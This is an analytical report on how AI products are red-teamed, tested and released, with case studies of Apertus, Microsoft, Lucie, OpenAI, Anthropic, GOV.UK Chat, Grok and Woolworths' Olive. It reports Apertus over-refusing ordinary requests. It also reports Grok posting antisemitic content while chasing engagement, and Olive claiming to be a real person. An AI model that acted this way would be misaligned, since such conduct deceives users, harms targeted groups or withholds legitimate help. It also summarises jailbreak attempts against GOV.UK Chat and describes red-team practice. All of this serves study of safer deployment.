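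Engineers ask how severe a fault is, whether they can reproduce it, what the repair would cost and what else it might break. Bullwinkel and colleagues find these questions much easier to answer for conventional security flaws than for harmful replies. If an outsider can reach internal systems through an old component, the severity is clear and a software update may fix the flaw. But people may disagree about whether a chatbot's cold reply to a bereaved user is a fault at all, and fixing it might mean retraining the model.

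Neither Microsoft's account nor the interviews by Ren and colleagues cover what lawyers or communications staff do when a release decision is due. Their concerns, as described here, are mostly inferred from court rulings and public failures, whereas red teamers have described their own work at length.

### Where their advice conflicts

Lawyers, engineers and communications staff disagree most clearly over questions about people. For lawyers, the safest course is to have the product refuse to discuss private individuals at all. Engineers will object that this makes the product less useful and requires it to guess who counts as private. Communications staff could take either side, because a false accusation looks bad, but so does a search engine that will not tell a tenant about her landlord's fraud conviction.

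Estimates can narrow the disagreement. Suppose the product gets 100,000 questions a month about private individuals, and one answer in 1,000 contains a false accusation. Refusing every question would prevent about 100 false accusations but also withhold about 99,900 other answers. If 80 of those accusations came in reply to 5,000 questions that mention crime, debt or dishonesty, refusing only those questions would prevent the 80 accusations and withhold 4,920 other answers. The other 20 would still appear in replies to ordinary questions, such as a neighbour asking whether a builder is any good. The lawyer may still object to those 20, because the company would be launching the product with an estimate of how many people it would defame.

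That estimate leads to another conflict, over recording known flaws. Engineers need the exact question, the reply, the version and the number of repeats to confirm a repair. The company's lawyers know that the builder's lawyers may one day read that record. In the United States, legal privilege may protect a lawyer's advice about a finding, but it generally does not protect the facts themselves. Without a record, though, the company could not show that it took care. Recording how the company responded to the flaw, and why, helps both engineers and lawyers, though the record will look terrible if the company chose to do nothing.

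A tester who writes "defamatory" in a report is drawing a legal conclusion, perhaps wrongly. An engineer can act on an observation such as "states that he went to prison; no cited page supports this". But a lawyer who edits reports for tone can also remove the urgency, and a manager who reads about "unsupported biographical content" may not realise that the product is calling innocent people criminals.

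Warnings cause a milder dispute. Lawyers want one beside every answer so that they can show a court that users saw it. Communications staff may be reluctant to launch a product with a notice that it makes things up. Engineers have reason to doubt that warnings prevent much harm, since someone who reads a false claim about a builder may also read the warning and still hire someone else.

Engineers disagree with almost everyone else about late repairs. A release candidate with a last-minute fix is a new version that nobody has fully tested, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair can introduce new risks. If the launch date can't move, the company has to choose between launching with a flaw it knows about and launching with a repair it has barely checked.

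### How Apertus decides

Under the Apertus project's published rule, a single risk that is both likely and severe can block a model's release, however well the model does on everything else. Xu and colleagues contrast this with performance, for which an average over many benchmarks is a reasonable guide. A model that regularly defamed people could not make up for it by being polite, as it could under the single 90 per cent pass mark in China's standard. Xu and colleagues do not quantify "likely" or "severe" when they state the rule, so it still depends heavily on judgement.

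Each release candidate goes through the safety benchmarks and then the manual tests, and failing the manual tests can block its release. It must also pass about 65 automated compatibility checks for things such as tool use, image input and repetitive text. Outside bodies with early access include Orange Cyberdefense and two Swiss government bodies. The Cyber-Defence Campus assesses the model's overall risk, and the Spiez Laboratory examines whether it could help someone make weapons.

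The safety and security lead then recommends whether to release the model. The recommendation and the full report on the manual tests both inform the decision. Including the full report is sensible because a one-line recommendation to release could easily leave out that the model did worse in Serbian, and a reader who disagrees with the lead needs the evidence to make their case.

In the published results, the team mostly asked what Apertus would add to existing risks. The altered copies, which did not refuse requests, produced realistic-looking weapons recipes, but the recipes the team examined were not sufficient for making a weapon at home and added nothing to what is already on the web. The team accepted the defamation results and the models' poor results on health advice in Serbian because it judged other commonly used open-weight models to be worse.

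Whether that reasoning holds depends on what people would do without Apertus. Releasing it helps a Serbian speaker who would otherwise ask a worse model, but it may harm one who would otherwise ask a pharmacist, and in her case the comparison with other models is irrelevant. The project aims to serve many languages and is backed by well-known public universities, so it may well attract people who did not trust other models. A wrong decision to release is also hard to undo, because the project cannot recall downloaded copies.

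The rule gives less protection against a model that is too cautious. Xu and colleagues tracked over-refusal throughout development to balance the safety tests, but the project released the finished models even though they still refused most of the requests in the over-refusal benchmark. This is to be expected when severe harm can block a release but lost usefulness can only weigh against it.

The project has made it easier for engineers to find out why a new version behaves worse than an old one. The team tests the copies saved after each stage of training on the same prompts to see which stage introduced the fault. This can also give the decision-makers a better idea of how much work a repair would take. A company that builds on someone else's model usually has no such copies to compare.

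### How Microsoft divides the work

At Microsoft, the AI red team identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to develop repairs. The red team didn't build the product and has no launch date of its own to meet, so it has less reason to overlook a flaw. The product team knows the code and can judge which repair will work, but it is also the team most eager to launch, and it must spend its own resources on the repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not describe who decides when a product team thinks a finding is not worth a delay, or whether the red team can stop a release. The omission is understandable in a paper about finding risks, but a company that copied only what the paper describes would have nobody to settle such a dispute.

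Disputes are more likely when severity is unclear. Microsoft's planned guidelines on conversations with people in distress should help, because they will list possible harms to the user, grouped by severity. A red teamer can then cite a standard that predates the dispute.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also recommend repeated rounds of testing and repair. They think "purple teaming", which continually combines attack and defence, may do more to make a system harder to attack than a single round of red teaming. But one of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines, and so try attacks the defenders have prepared for. Both views could be right at different times, since close cooperation should speed up repairs, while someone who has never seen the defences may be better at finding what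 the repairs missed.

### Seventeen accounts from China

Ren and colleagues describe a much less orderly process for getting findings to the people who decide. They found interviewees through networks such as LinkedIn and WeChat, then asked them to recommend others. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions, and the remaining 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. The interviewees had worked on products for a range of uses, including online shopping, social media, education and psychological therapy.

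Eleven of them described red teaming that started only after the software was built, and four described testing just before the public release. By then, the company has spent most of the money, and a serious finding means expensive rework and a missed release date. Ren and colleagues call the resulting pushback organisational resistance. One contractor said that on the fifth day of testing, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

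A contractor's team was testing weather-prediction software when it found a way in and paused the sensors linked to the AI system. The team also produced fake news of weather disasters, with some entertaining touches, which the contractor's managers first thought might work as social media promotion. When they understood the implications, they angrily ordered the attacks to stop. The flaw was in the system's basic design, and the defenders had no way to fix it.

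Another interviewee tested an app for trying on make-up and clothes virtually. Early results did not meet Apple's App Store requirements, which put the team under a lot of pressure. She described a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. Because Apple had set a minimum standard, they were presumably arguing about how to meet it rather than whether to try.

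The testers often had little power over the decision to release. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns, who would probably have struggled to persuade a product director to postpone a launch.

Some companies had also limited what testers looked for before testing began. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet. His job was to write prompts and check whether the chatbot repeated any of the terms. At a social media company, four people divided up a keyword list, and one said their discussions never went beyond the assigned words. A product can pass such a test and still defame people, because a false statement such as "he went to prison for fraud" may not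 contain any of the listed words.

The expert's manager also told the red team to use its imagination and avoid attacks already described online, on the assumption that the engineers would have fixed those. Looking for new attacks is worthwhile, but known attacks take little effort to test and are the ones outsiders are most likely to try. If nobody checks the assumption, the decision-makers may believe that the product resists known attacks when nobody has tested it against them.

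An engineer at an online shopping company described the most cynical policy. She said her company put shareholders first because violations were common in the industry and regulators were unlikely to single it out. It aimed to be "the second least" compliant company on AI safety. In her account, becoming the safest company would make its product worse for customers, and it could escape attention by being second-worst. This policy works only if regulators punish just the worst offender, and an injured person can still sue.

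At a company developing a therapy chatbot, staff offered to meet test users who showed signs of distress and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. They considered this a duty because the users were helping them test the system.

A sample like this can show that such things happen and suggest why, but not how common they are. One credible account of a boss who wanted the defenders to win shows that a reassuring red-team report may reflect pressure on the testers. Even if Ren and colleagues had chosen their 17 interviewees at random, a count of 11 would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 40 to 83 per cent. Their selection was not random, and people recruited through acquaintances may have similar jobs and complaints.

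The study also mainly gives the testers' side. A manager might reply that some attacks were unrealistic, or that the company had already planned a repair. The government keyword lists may be particular to China, but late testing and pressure to launch are not obviously limited to it. The experts Ofcom consulted also knew of companies so eager to launch that they did not act on their findings. Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, while designs are easier to change. This would reduce the cost of repairs, but it would not by itself help the company that wants to be second-worst, because that company already knows what it is choosing.

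### Lucie's early launch

Public decisions give some idea of how the same pressures work elsewhere, though companies choose what to disclose. Lucie was a government-backed French-language chatbot meant as an alternative to products such as ChatGPT. *French AI chatbot taken offline after wild answers led to online ridicule* (Guy, 2025) reports that Lucie opened to the public on a Thursday in January 2025 and that its developers had taken it offline by the Saturday.

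Users had posted Lucie's answers online. It described cow's eggs as a healthy and nutritious food, gave the square root of a goat as one, and worked out 5 × (3 + 2) as 17, apparently by ignoring the brackets. The answers mostly damaged the reputation of Lucie and its backers, a few weeks before France was to host an international summit on AI. They did not defame anyone or expose private data.

Linagora, a company in the consortium behind Lucie, said the release had come "prematurely" and the team had got carried away by its enthusiasm. It called Lucie an academic research project in its early stages and admitted it should have explained the model's limits more clearly. A clear notice that Lucie was an unfinished research model would not have corrected its arithmetic, but it might have made the mistakes less newsworthy. Communications staff who fear that a prominent warning will put people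 off could weigh that concern against this possible benefit.

The director of Linagora said the team would update the model and test it privately before another public launch. A private test before this launch would probably have revealed the problem, since users found it within two days by asking simple questions. Guy does not say what the consortium had tested or who approved the launch, so it is unclear from his report whether the team missed these failures or knew of them and launched anyway.

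### OpenAI's suspended explicit mode

OpenAI reversed one release decision before the public had used the product. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults starting that December. OpenAI postponed the launch to early 2026, and in March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. OpenAI confirmed this to the newspaper, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. When AFP asked for more, a spokesperson said the company had "nothing further to add" (*OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*, 2026).

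Most of what is known about why OpenAI shelved erotic ChatGPT comes from the Financial Times and its unnamed sources. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives a detailed summary, with recognisable engineering, legal and communications concerns.

OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found it harder than expected to make them produce it reliably. When the engineers used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios, which were difficult to filter out. Telling the engineers to add a better filter would have helped little, because they had apparently been trying to do that already.

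The system for keeping children out also made mistakes. It estimated users' ages from their behaviour rather than from an identity check. The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10 per cent of users, while *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, published by The Decoder, reports that the system took minors for adults in about 12 per cent of cases. The 12 per cent figure is more useful for this decision, because mistaking an adult for a child is only an annoyance. With the 100 million underage users a week that The Decoder mentions, it would mean that the system treated about 12 million children as adults. Most of them might never have asked for erotic content, but even a small share would have been a very large number of children.

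OpenAI could have made the system stricter, but that would have shut out more adults. An identity check would have reduced both kinds of error, but adults would have had to prove who they were before an intimate conversation. Neither option would have solved the problem of the illegal scenarios.

The legal risks were also growing. The Next Web counts at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to users' deaths, and reports that OpenAI had just listed them among the main risks to its business in a document for investors. Several American states had passed or proposed laws requiring age checks for adult material. OpenAI's advisers on well-being warned that erotic conversations could lead to unhealthy emotional attachments. The Decoder reports that they had already opposed the mode unanimously, which suggests that their opposition alone was not enough to stop it.

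Some investors asked why OpenAI should risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside". The Next Web's suggestion that this objection may have been decisive is reasonable, but only a guess. Sriram, summarising the newspaper's report for Reuters, puts more weight on OpenAI's wish to concentrate on its core products, and the company cancelled its video generator Sora in the same week. OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

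If the filters and age checks were the main obstacle to ChatGPT's adult-content mode, better engineering could bring it back. If investors were the obstacle, even a perfectly safe version might not be released, and they might have objected less to a risky product that made more money. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the mode still had no launch date.

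OpenAI's reversal was more embarrassing because it had announced the mode before testing it properly. The Next Web criticises the company for promising the mode before solving the technical problems or addressing its advisers' concerns. Once a chief executive has named a release month, every serious test finding puts a public promise at risk as well as a schedule. OpenAI deserves some credit for breaking that promise. The mode's failures would have been harder to reverse than Lucie's, because the people most at risk were children.

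### Anthropic's pause on general release

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of all new frontier models, its most advanced ones, until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the aim as making sure that safety and security measures keep up with development.

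The pause does not apply to AI development as a whole. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable. He argues that the danger from a model depends partly on its makers' safeguards, how they test them, and whether they are willing to hold a model back when something looks wrong. On this view, a release decision concerns the model and its filters together, so a model too risky to release today could be acceptable next year with better filters.

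A condition of this kind is better than a fixed delay, because the date can arrive before the repair is finished. But it is only as strict as the standard for "improve", and outsiders can check it only if they know what the filters have to achieve. It also concerns misuse. A filter that stops people from using a model to plan a cyberattack will not catch the neighbour's honest question about the builder, so even a strict version would leave much of the launch testing to do.

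Amodei openly acknowledges that a reputation for restraint benefits Anthropic. He writes that many people have joined the company because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, communications staff have a reason to support caution beyond fear of bad headlines. A sceptic could answer that a company that gains from looking careful may prefer visible gestures to routine fixes. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead, but this is the company's own account.

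He proposes two checks that would make such decisions depend less on the company's word. One is legislation requiring AI companies to assess risks and submit to testing and audits. The other is embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. Their access would let them see findings before managers had softened them, and would make it much harder for a company to claim later that it had not known, though it would not by itself give them a vote on the release.

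## Limited release, monitoring and later updates

A launch test covers one version of a product and the questions its testers thought of. After launch, the public asks other questions and the maker changes the product, sometimes within days. On 29 September 2026, the US government launched a chatbot on its America.gov website. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the chatbot at first contradicted several of President Trump's false claims, including his claim to have won the 2020 election, but soon stopped answering some political questions. By the third day, any first-day test results for those questions were out of date.

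Developers can release a product gradually, so that hundreds of people ask it unexpected questions before millions do. They can also retest it after each change.

### GOV.UK Chat's gradual release

The Government Digital Service has widened access to GOV.UK Chat in four steps since 2023:

| Period | Who had access | Published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 1,000 invited people | 157 survey responses |
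| From November 2024 | Website users, through a waiting list | 10,136 users, 23,838 questions |
| Four weeks in 2025 | Testers of the GOV.UK app | 641 users, 2,670 questions |
| 26 March to 14 May 2026 | All app users, without an announcement | Over 7,800 users, over 15,000 questions |

The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that nearly 70 per cent of those surveyed found the answers useful, but that the answers were not accurate enough for a government website. The team also saw a few hallucinations, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* quotes Paul Willmott, a senior official, as saying that some answers were "challenging, or abusive, or even seductive".

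Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Test prompts could not have revealed this problem because it lay in how people read the answers. Other well-known organisations may face the same problem if they rely on a notice that answers may contain mistakes.

Before the second pilot, the team added a check on each answer, filters to decide which questions the chatbot should answer, and an introduction that explained the risk of errors. The Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) adds that experts from the tax authority scored the answers as the team revised the product. The waiting list let the team control how many people joined.

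In *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), published the same day, the Government Digital Service acknowledged that the chatbot had produced inappropriate output during internal testing and that jailbreaks remained possible. Although the larger pilot had not yet begun, it assured the public that only people trying to provoke such output would see it.

By March 2026 the team could report on both the website and app pilots. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76 per cent in the earliest benchmark to 90 per cent. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets every standard for published GOV.UK content, and many of the failures were answers that covered only part of a question. The product also moved from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's during this period, so it is unclear from these figures how much the team's own repairs contributed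 to the rise.

By watching people use the chatbot on the website, the team found that some received no answer because their questions were ambiguous. The team then let the chatbot ask users what they meant. The chatbot now answers 88 per cent of the questions within its scope.

Users tried to jailbreak the chatbot 508 times during the two pilots, about once for every 52 questions, and the filters stopped every attempt. No red team could have measured how often real users would try, though it is less certain that none succeeded. By the rule of three, 508 independent attempts without a success would put the true success rate below about 0.6 per cent. But the team can count only the attempts it notices, and a jailbreak that fooled the filters might also go uncounted. DSIT reports that the AI Security Institute's assessment and a separate security check both found the chatbot resilient overall,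 with the warning that nobody could guarantee that every attempt would fail.

The fourth step was a soft launch, in which the team opened the chatbot to all app users without publicising it. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) says that performance over the next seven weeks matched the latest pilot, and the official launch followed on 14 May. The app had 563,000 registered users, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, so only about 1.4 per cent of them had tried the chatbot by then. Avoiding publicity is an easy way to limit the number of users. It also keeps out many of the journalists and pranksters who would try the chatbot after a press release, so good performance during a soft launch is weak evidence of how the chatbot will perform after the official one.

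If 90 per cent of 15,000 answers are accurate, about 1,500 are not. In August the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the product experimental, but described the risk of inaccuracy as "small". A rate of one in ten is not small, even if many of those answers are only incomplete. The same post reports that users found the chatbot more capable than they had expected from a government, which may make them less inclined to check its answers.

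A failure that occurs once in 100,000 questions would have a 77 per cent chance of not appearing among the 26,500 questions in the two pilots. Users also report only the failures they recognise, so somebody has to read the answers. The Government Digital Service's staff reviewed 1,084 pairs of questions and answers from the website pilot, and answers to 1,338 questions from the app pilot, half of the total. A search company could review answers that name private people in the same way, though each would take longer to check.

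### Sixteen hours of Grok

In early July 2025, Elon Musk announced that an update would "significantly" improve Grok, which answers posts on X. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed some of the code behind Grok's replies. The next day Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without provocation. xAI noticed that morning and disabled the chatbot's replies at about 3 pm, 16 hours after the update went live.

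Musk at first put much of the blame on users, writing on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. PBS's *Musk's AI company scrubs posts after Grok chatbot makes comments praising Hitler* reports that the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, called the posts "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". A Turkish court also blocked at least some of Grok's content that week, but over alleged insults to President Erdoğan and others.

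xAI apologised late on Friday 11 July for what it called Grok's "horrific behavior". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its explanation at length. The update had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. To find the harmful ones, engineers ran ablations, experiments in which they remove parts of a system and see what changes. They blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) also reproduces. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

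Each of Grok's instructions might have passed a quick review. Together, by xAI's account, they led Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its core values and to follow the earlier posts in a thread, so its reply was likely to be hateful if those posts were. Microsoft's chatbot Tay had failed in much the same way nine years earlier. xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system around it and published the new system prompt.

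The explanation is detailed and plausible, but it makes the episode sound more accidental than it may have been. The line about political correctness closely resembles an instruction xAI had deliberately published a few days earlier. The passages Engadget quotes also do not cover why old instructions were still in the code or whether anyone tested the update before it went live.

xAI had also promised better controls less than two months earlier. In May, Grok had kept bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the system prompt. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists the promises: public system prompts, a review of every change to them, and a team watching Grok's answers around the clock. None of these prevented the July failure. A review of the prompt may miss instructions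 that come in through a change of code, and people who watch the answers can react only after the public has seen some of them.

### What to test after a change

The size of a change is a poor guide to how much testing it needs. A few lines of text turned Grok's output from tolerable to extremely offensive without a new model, and DPD blamed its chatbot's swearing on a routine system update.

Repeating the whole launch test after every edit would be impractical for a product that changes each week, so many teams run a smaller set of old prompts on each new version, which is called regression testing. For Grok, the set would have had to include whole threads containing extremist posts, because single polite questions would not have triggered the fault. If the July update made Grok endorse hatred in 5 per cent of such threads, a test of 100 threads would have produced at least one such reply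 more than 99 times in 100. But if an update raised the failure rate only from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the same test would miss the problem about four times in five, because all 100 replies would be clean.

The Government Digital Service requires each change to GOV.UK Chat to improve performance on at least one of the team's six criteria without making it worse on the others. The team also refuses to write special fixes for particular questions, because the chatbot has to cover hundreds of thousands of pages. This makes sense for a public guidance service, but if a chatbot repeatedly produces a false claim that someone has a criminal conviction, that person might reasonably prefer an immediate special fix to waiting for a general one.

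Updates meant to improve the user experience can also affect safety. GOV.UK Chat takes an average of 10.7 seconds to answer, and users in a test were happier with faster replies. The team is considering "streaming", which shows the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest. But one of its filters checks the finished answer before the user sees any of it. The Government Digital Service acknowledges that streaming would therefore require redesigning some of the filters. Without that redesign, users could see unchecked text.

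Someone other than the product's maker may have made the change. DSIT does not train the model behind GOV.UK Chat, and according to its record, staff constantly watch for outside updates that could affect performance. A small shop that rents a model is also exposed to such updates, but usually has nobody assigned to watch for them.

### Olive and its mother

Woolworths, an Australian supermarket chain, has a phone assistant called Olive that asks some callers for their date of birth. In February 2026 customers complained that Olive responded by talking about its mother, who it said was born in the same year as the caller. Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats* (2026) quotes a version about an uncle who was one of the first fuel cells. Other callers heard fake typing noises. RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be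 human* (2026) cites an X post by someone whose mother had phoned Woolworths. Olive apparently insisted to her that it was a real person and talked about its own mother's "angry voice".

Woolworths said that a staff member had scripted Olive's responses about birthdays several years earlier to make it more personable, although they looked like something a language model had made up. The company removed them after the complaints. The new version of Olive that Woolworths was developing with Google had not yet launched, so it did not produce these responses.

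The company's explanation fits the fuel-cell uncle well. It fits the reported claim to be a real person less well, though that report rests on one second-hand account. It also doesn't explain why customers suddenly began complaining about jokes that were years old. Wilson, in *Woolworths AI assistant keeps telling people that it has a mother*, notes that Olive began as a chatbot on the website and now handles many of the company's phone calls. Perhaps jokes that customers could skim past on a screen were harder to tolerate when read aloud while they waited to ask about an order.

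Uri Gal, who studies business information systems, suggests in the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) that the birth date triggered a "fun fact" from an old decision tree, a set of fixed rules for choosing replies. He is more worried about wrong prices, which matter more to customers on a tight budget than Olive's talk of a mother. Testers had found errors in the prices of basic items, and when Gal asked what a product cost, Olive checked whether it was in stock and explained the pickup fees. He points out that a model that is not properly connected to a live database can give an out-of-date price.

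Old text caused trouble for both Grok and Olive, although the harms were not comparable. A team that tests only its latest additions will miss such text. A tester who phoned Olive, gave a date of birth and stayed on the line would have heard the remarks about its mother within about a minute.

### What to have ready on launch day

A company first needs a way to switch the product off, preferably in parts. DPD kept its chatbot but turned off the AI component, and Meta withdrew its account-recovery tool without closing Instagram. Someone also needs the authority to switch it off. xAI saw the bad replies in the morning but didn't stop them until the afternoon, a long delay on a social network. For GOV.UK Chat, DSIT names the Director of Products and Services as the senior person responsible. A company launching just before a weekend would also want to know who is responsible during it.

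People need a way to complain about a product even if they have never used it. DSIT's record gives an email address for GOV.UK Chat. In the Munich case, the publisher's lawyers wrote to an address where Google did not process complaints. A company that ignores such a message can still face legal consequences, so complaints have to reach someone who can correct the product.

People will use any feedback channel for other purposes. Readers commenting on the Government Digital Service's blog posts about GOV.UK Chat asked for help with visas, council tax and their children's benefits, and staff had to remove personal information from at least one comment. A complaints form will also collect private details, which the maker has to protect.

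The Apertus project has a public repository where people can report the model's failures. This suits a model that anyone can download, because the project cannot see what happens on other people's computers. Public reports also let companies that build on Apertus learn from each other's problems. But a public list is the wrong place for someone to report that the model calls them a fraudster, since the complaint would spread the accusation. Security flaws also need a private reporting channel until they are fixed.

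Staff need logs to investigate a complaint. DSIT keeps questions, answers and the details of each model response for 12 months. Keeping the intermediate responses should help engineers find the stage at which an answer went wrong. Only authorised members of the team can read the records, and the administration system logs who has used it. A company worried about defamation would also want to keep the retrieved pages and the exact warning shown on the screen. However, a year of private conversations is a target for thieves. DSIT reduces that risk by rejecting questions that contain recognisable personal data before it stores them.

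Many software companies also pay bug bounties to outsiders who report security flaws privately. Paradox.ai promised to start doing so only after the McHire flaws became known. Bounties work best for flaws that an outsider can demonstrate and repeat, such as a missing permission check. They are less suited to false statements about a person, because such a statement may appear in one reply out of 50 and the victim should not have to prove it to a security team.

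Finally, a person should answer the press, not the product. xAI published its apology through Grok's own account on X. When users mocked the repair, the same account replied that "MechaHitler" was a "bug-induced nightmare we've exterminated". Readers could easily mistake such a reply for a company statement, although a model may have no information about its own repair. The Government Digital Service handles this better. Its lead product manager, Sam Dub, answered readers' questions below the report on the pilots in his own name, including questions about energy use and the choice of model.

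### Effects that appear only in use

*Reality Check* argues that the usual tests provide little information about what happens when people use AI. It distinguishes a system's immediate output (first-order effects) from the longer-term results of using it (second-order effects). Benchmarks measure only the output. For instance, a benchmark could estimate how often a search summary invents a criminal record, but not whether a builder's neighbours believe the invented record or how many jobs the builder loses because of it.

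The paper recommends combining red teaming with field testing, which can show how common failures are in regular use. A UK government guide, *The Mitigating Hidden AI Risks Toolkit*, makes a similar case about workplaces. In its example, a team's members become tired and less productive as AI takes over their routine tasks. Better training data and stricter filters would not solve this problem, and managers might never connect it with AI.

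GOV.UK Chat supports this argument. After three rounds of internal testing, the team learned from real users that the government's name made some people too trusting. Still, *Reality Check* is a position paper, not an experiment, and it criticises reliance on benchmarks, not testing before release. It recommends using benchmarks before, during and after deployment. Testers could have found the faults in the July version of Grok by reading its replies before release, without a theory of second-order effects.

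The strongest reason not to leave too much to field testing is that later correction cannot undo some harms. xAI deleted Grok's posts, but screenshots kept circulating, according to *Elon Musk's Grok AI under fire for controversial antisemitic outputs*, published by afaqs!. Wolf River allegedly lost a contract even after telling the customer that Google's claim was wrong. An intimate fake image of a real person can reach thousands of phones before a company improves its filter.

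Other mistakes are easier to correct. Air Canada could refund the fare its chatbot got wrong, and Woolworths could delete a joke. A pilot is a reasonable way to find such mistakes if someone monitors it and the users know they are taking part. Testing for irreversible failures has to happen before anyone outside the organisation sees the product. In 2023 the Government Digital Service had colleagues try to break GOV.UK Chat, then gave it to a dozen users, and then invited a thousand.
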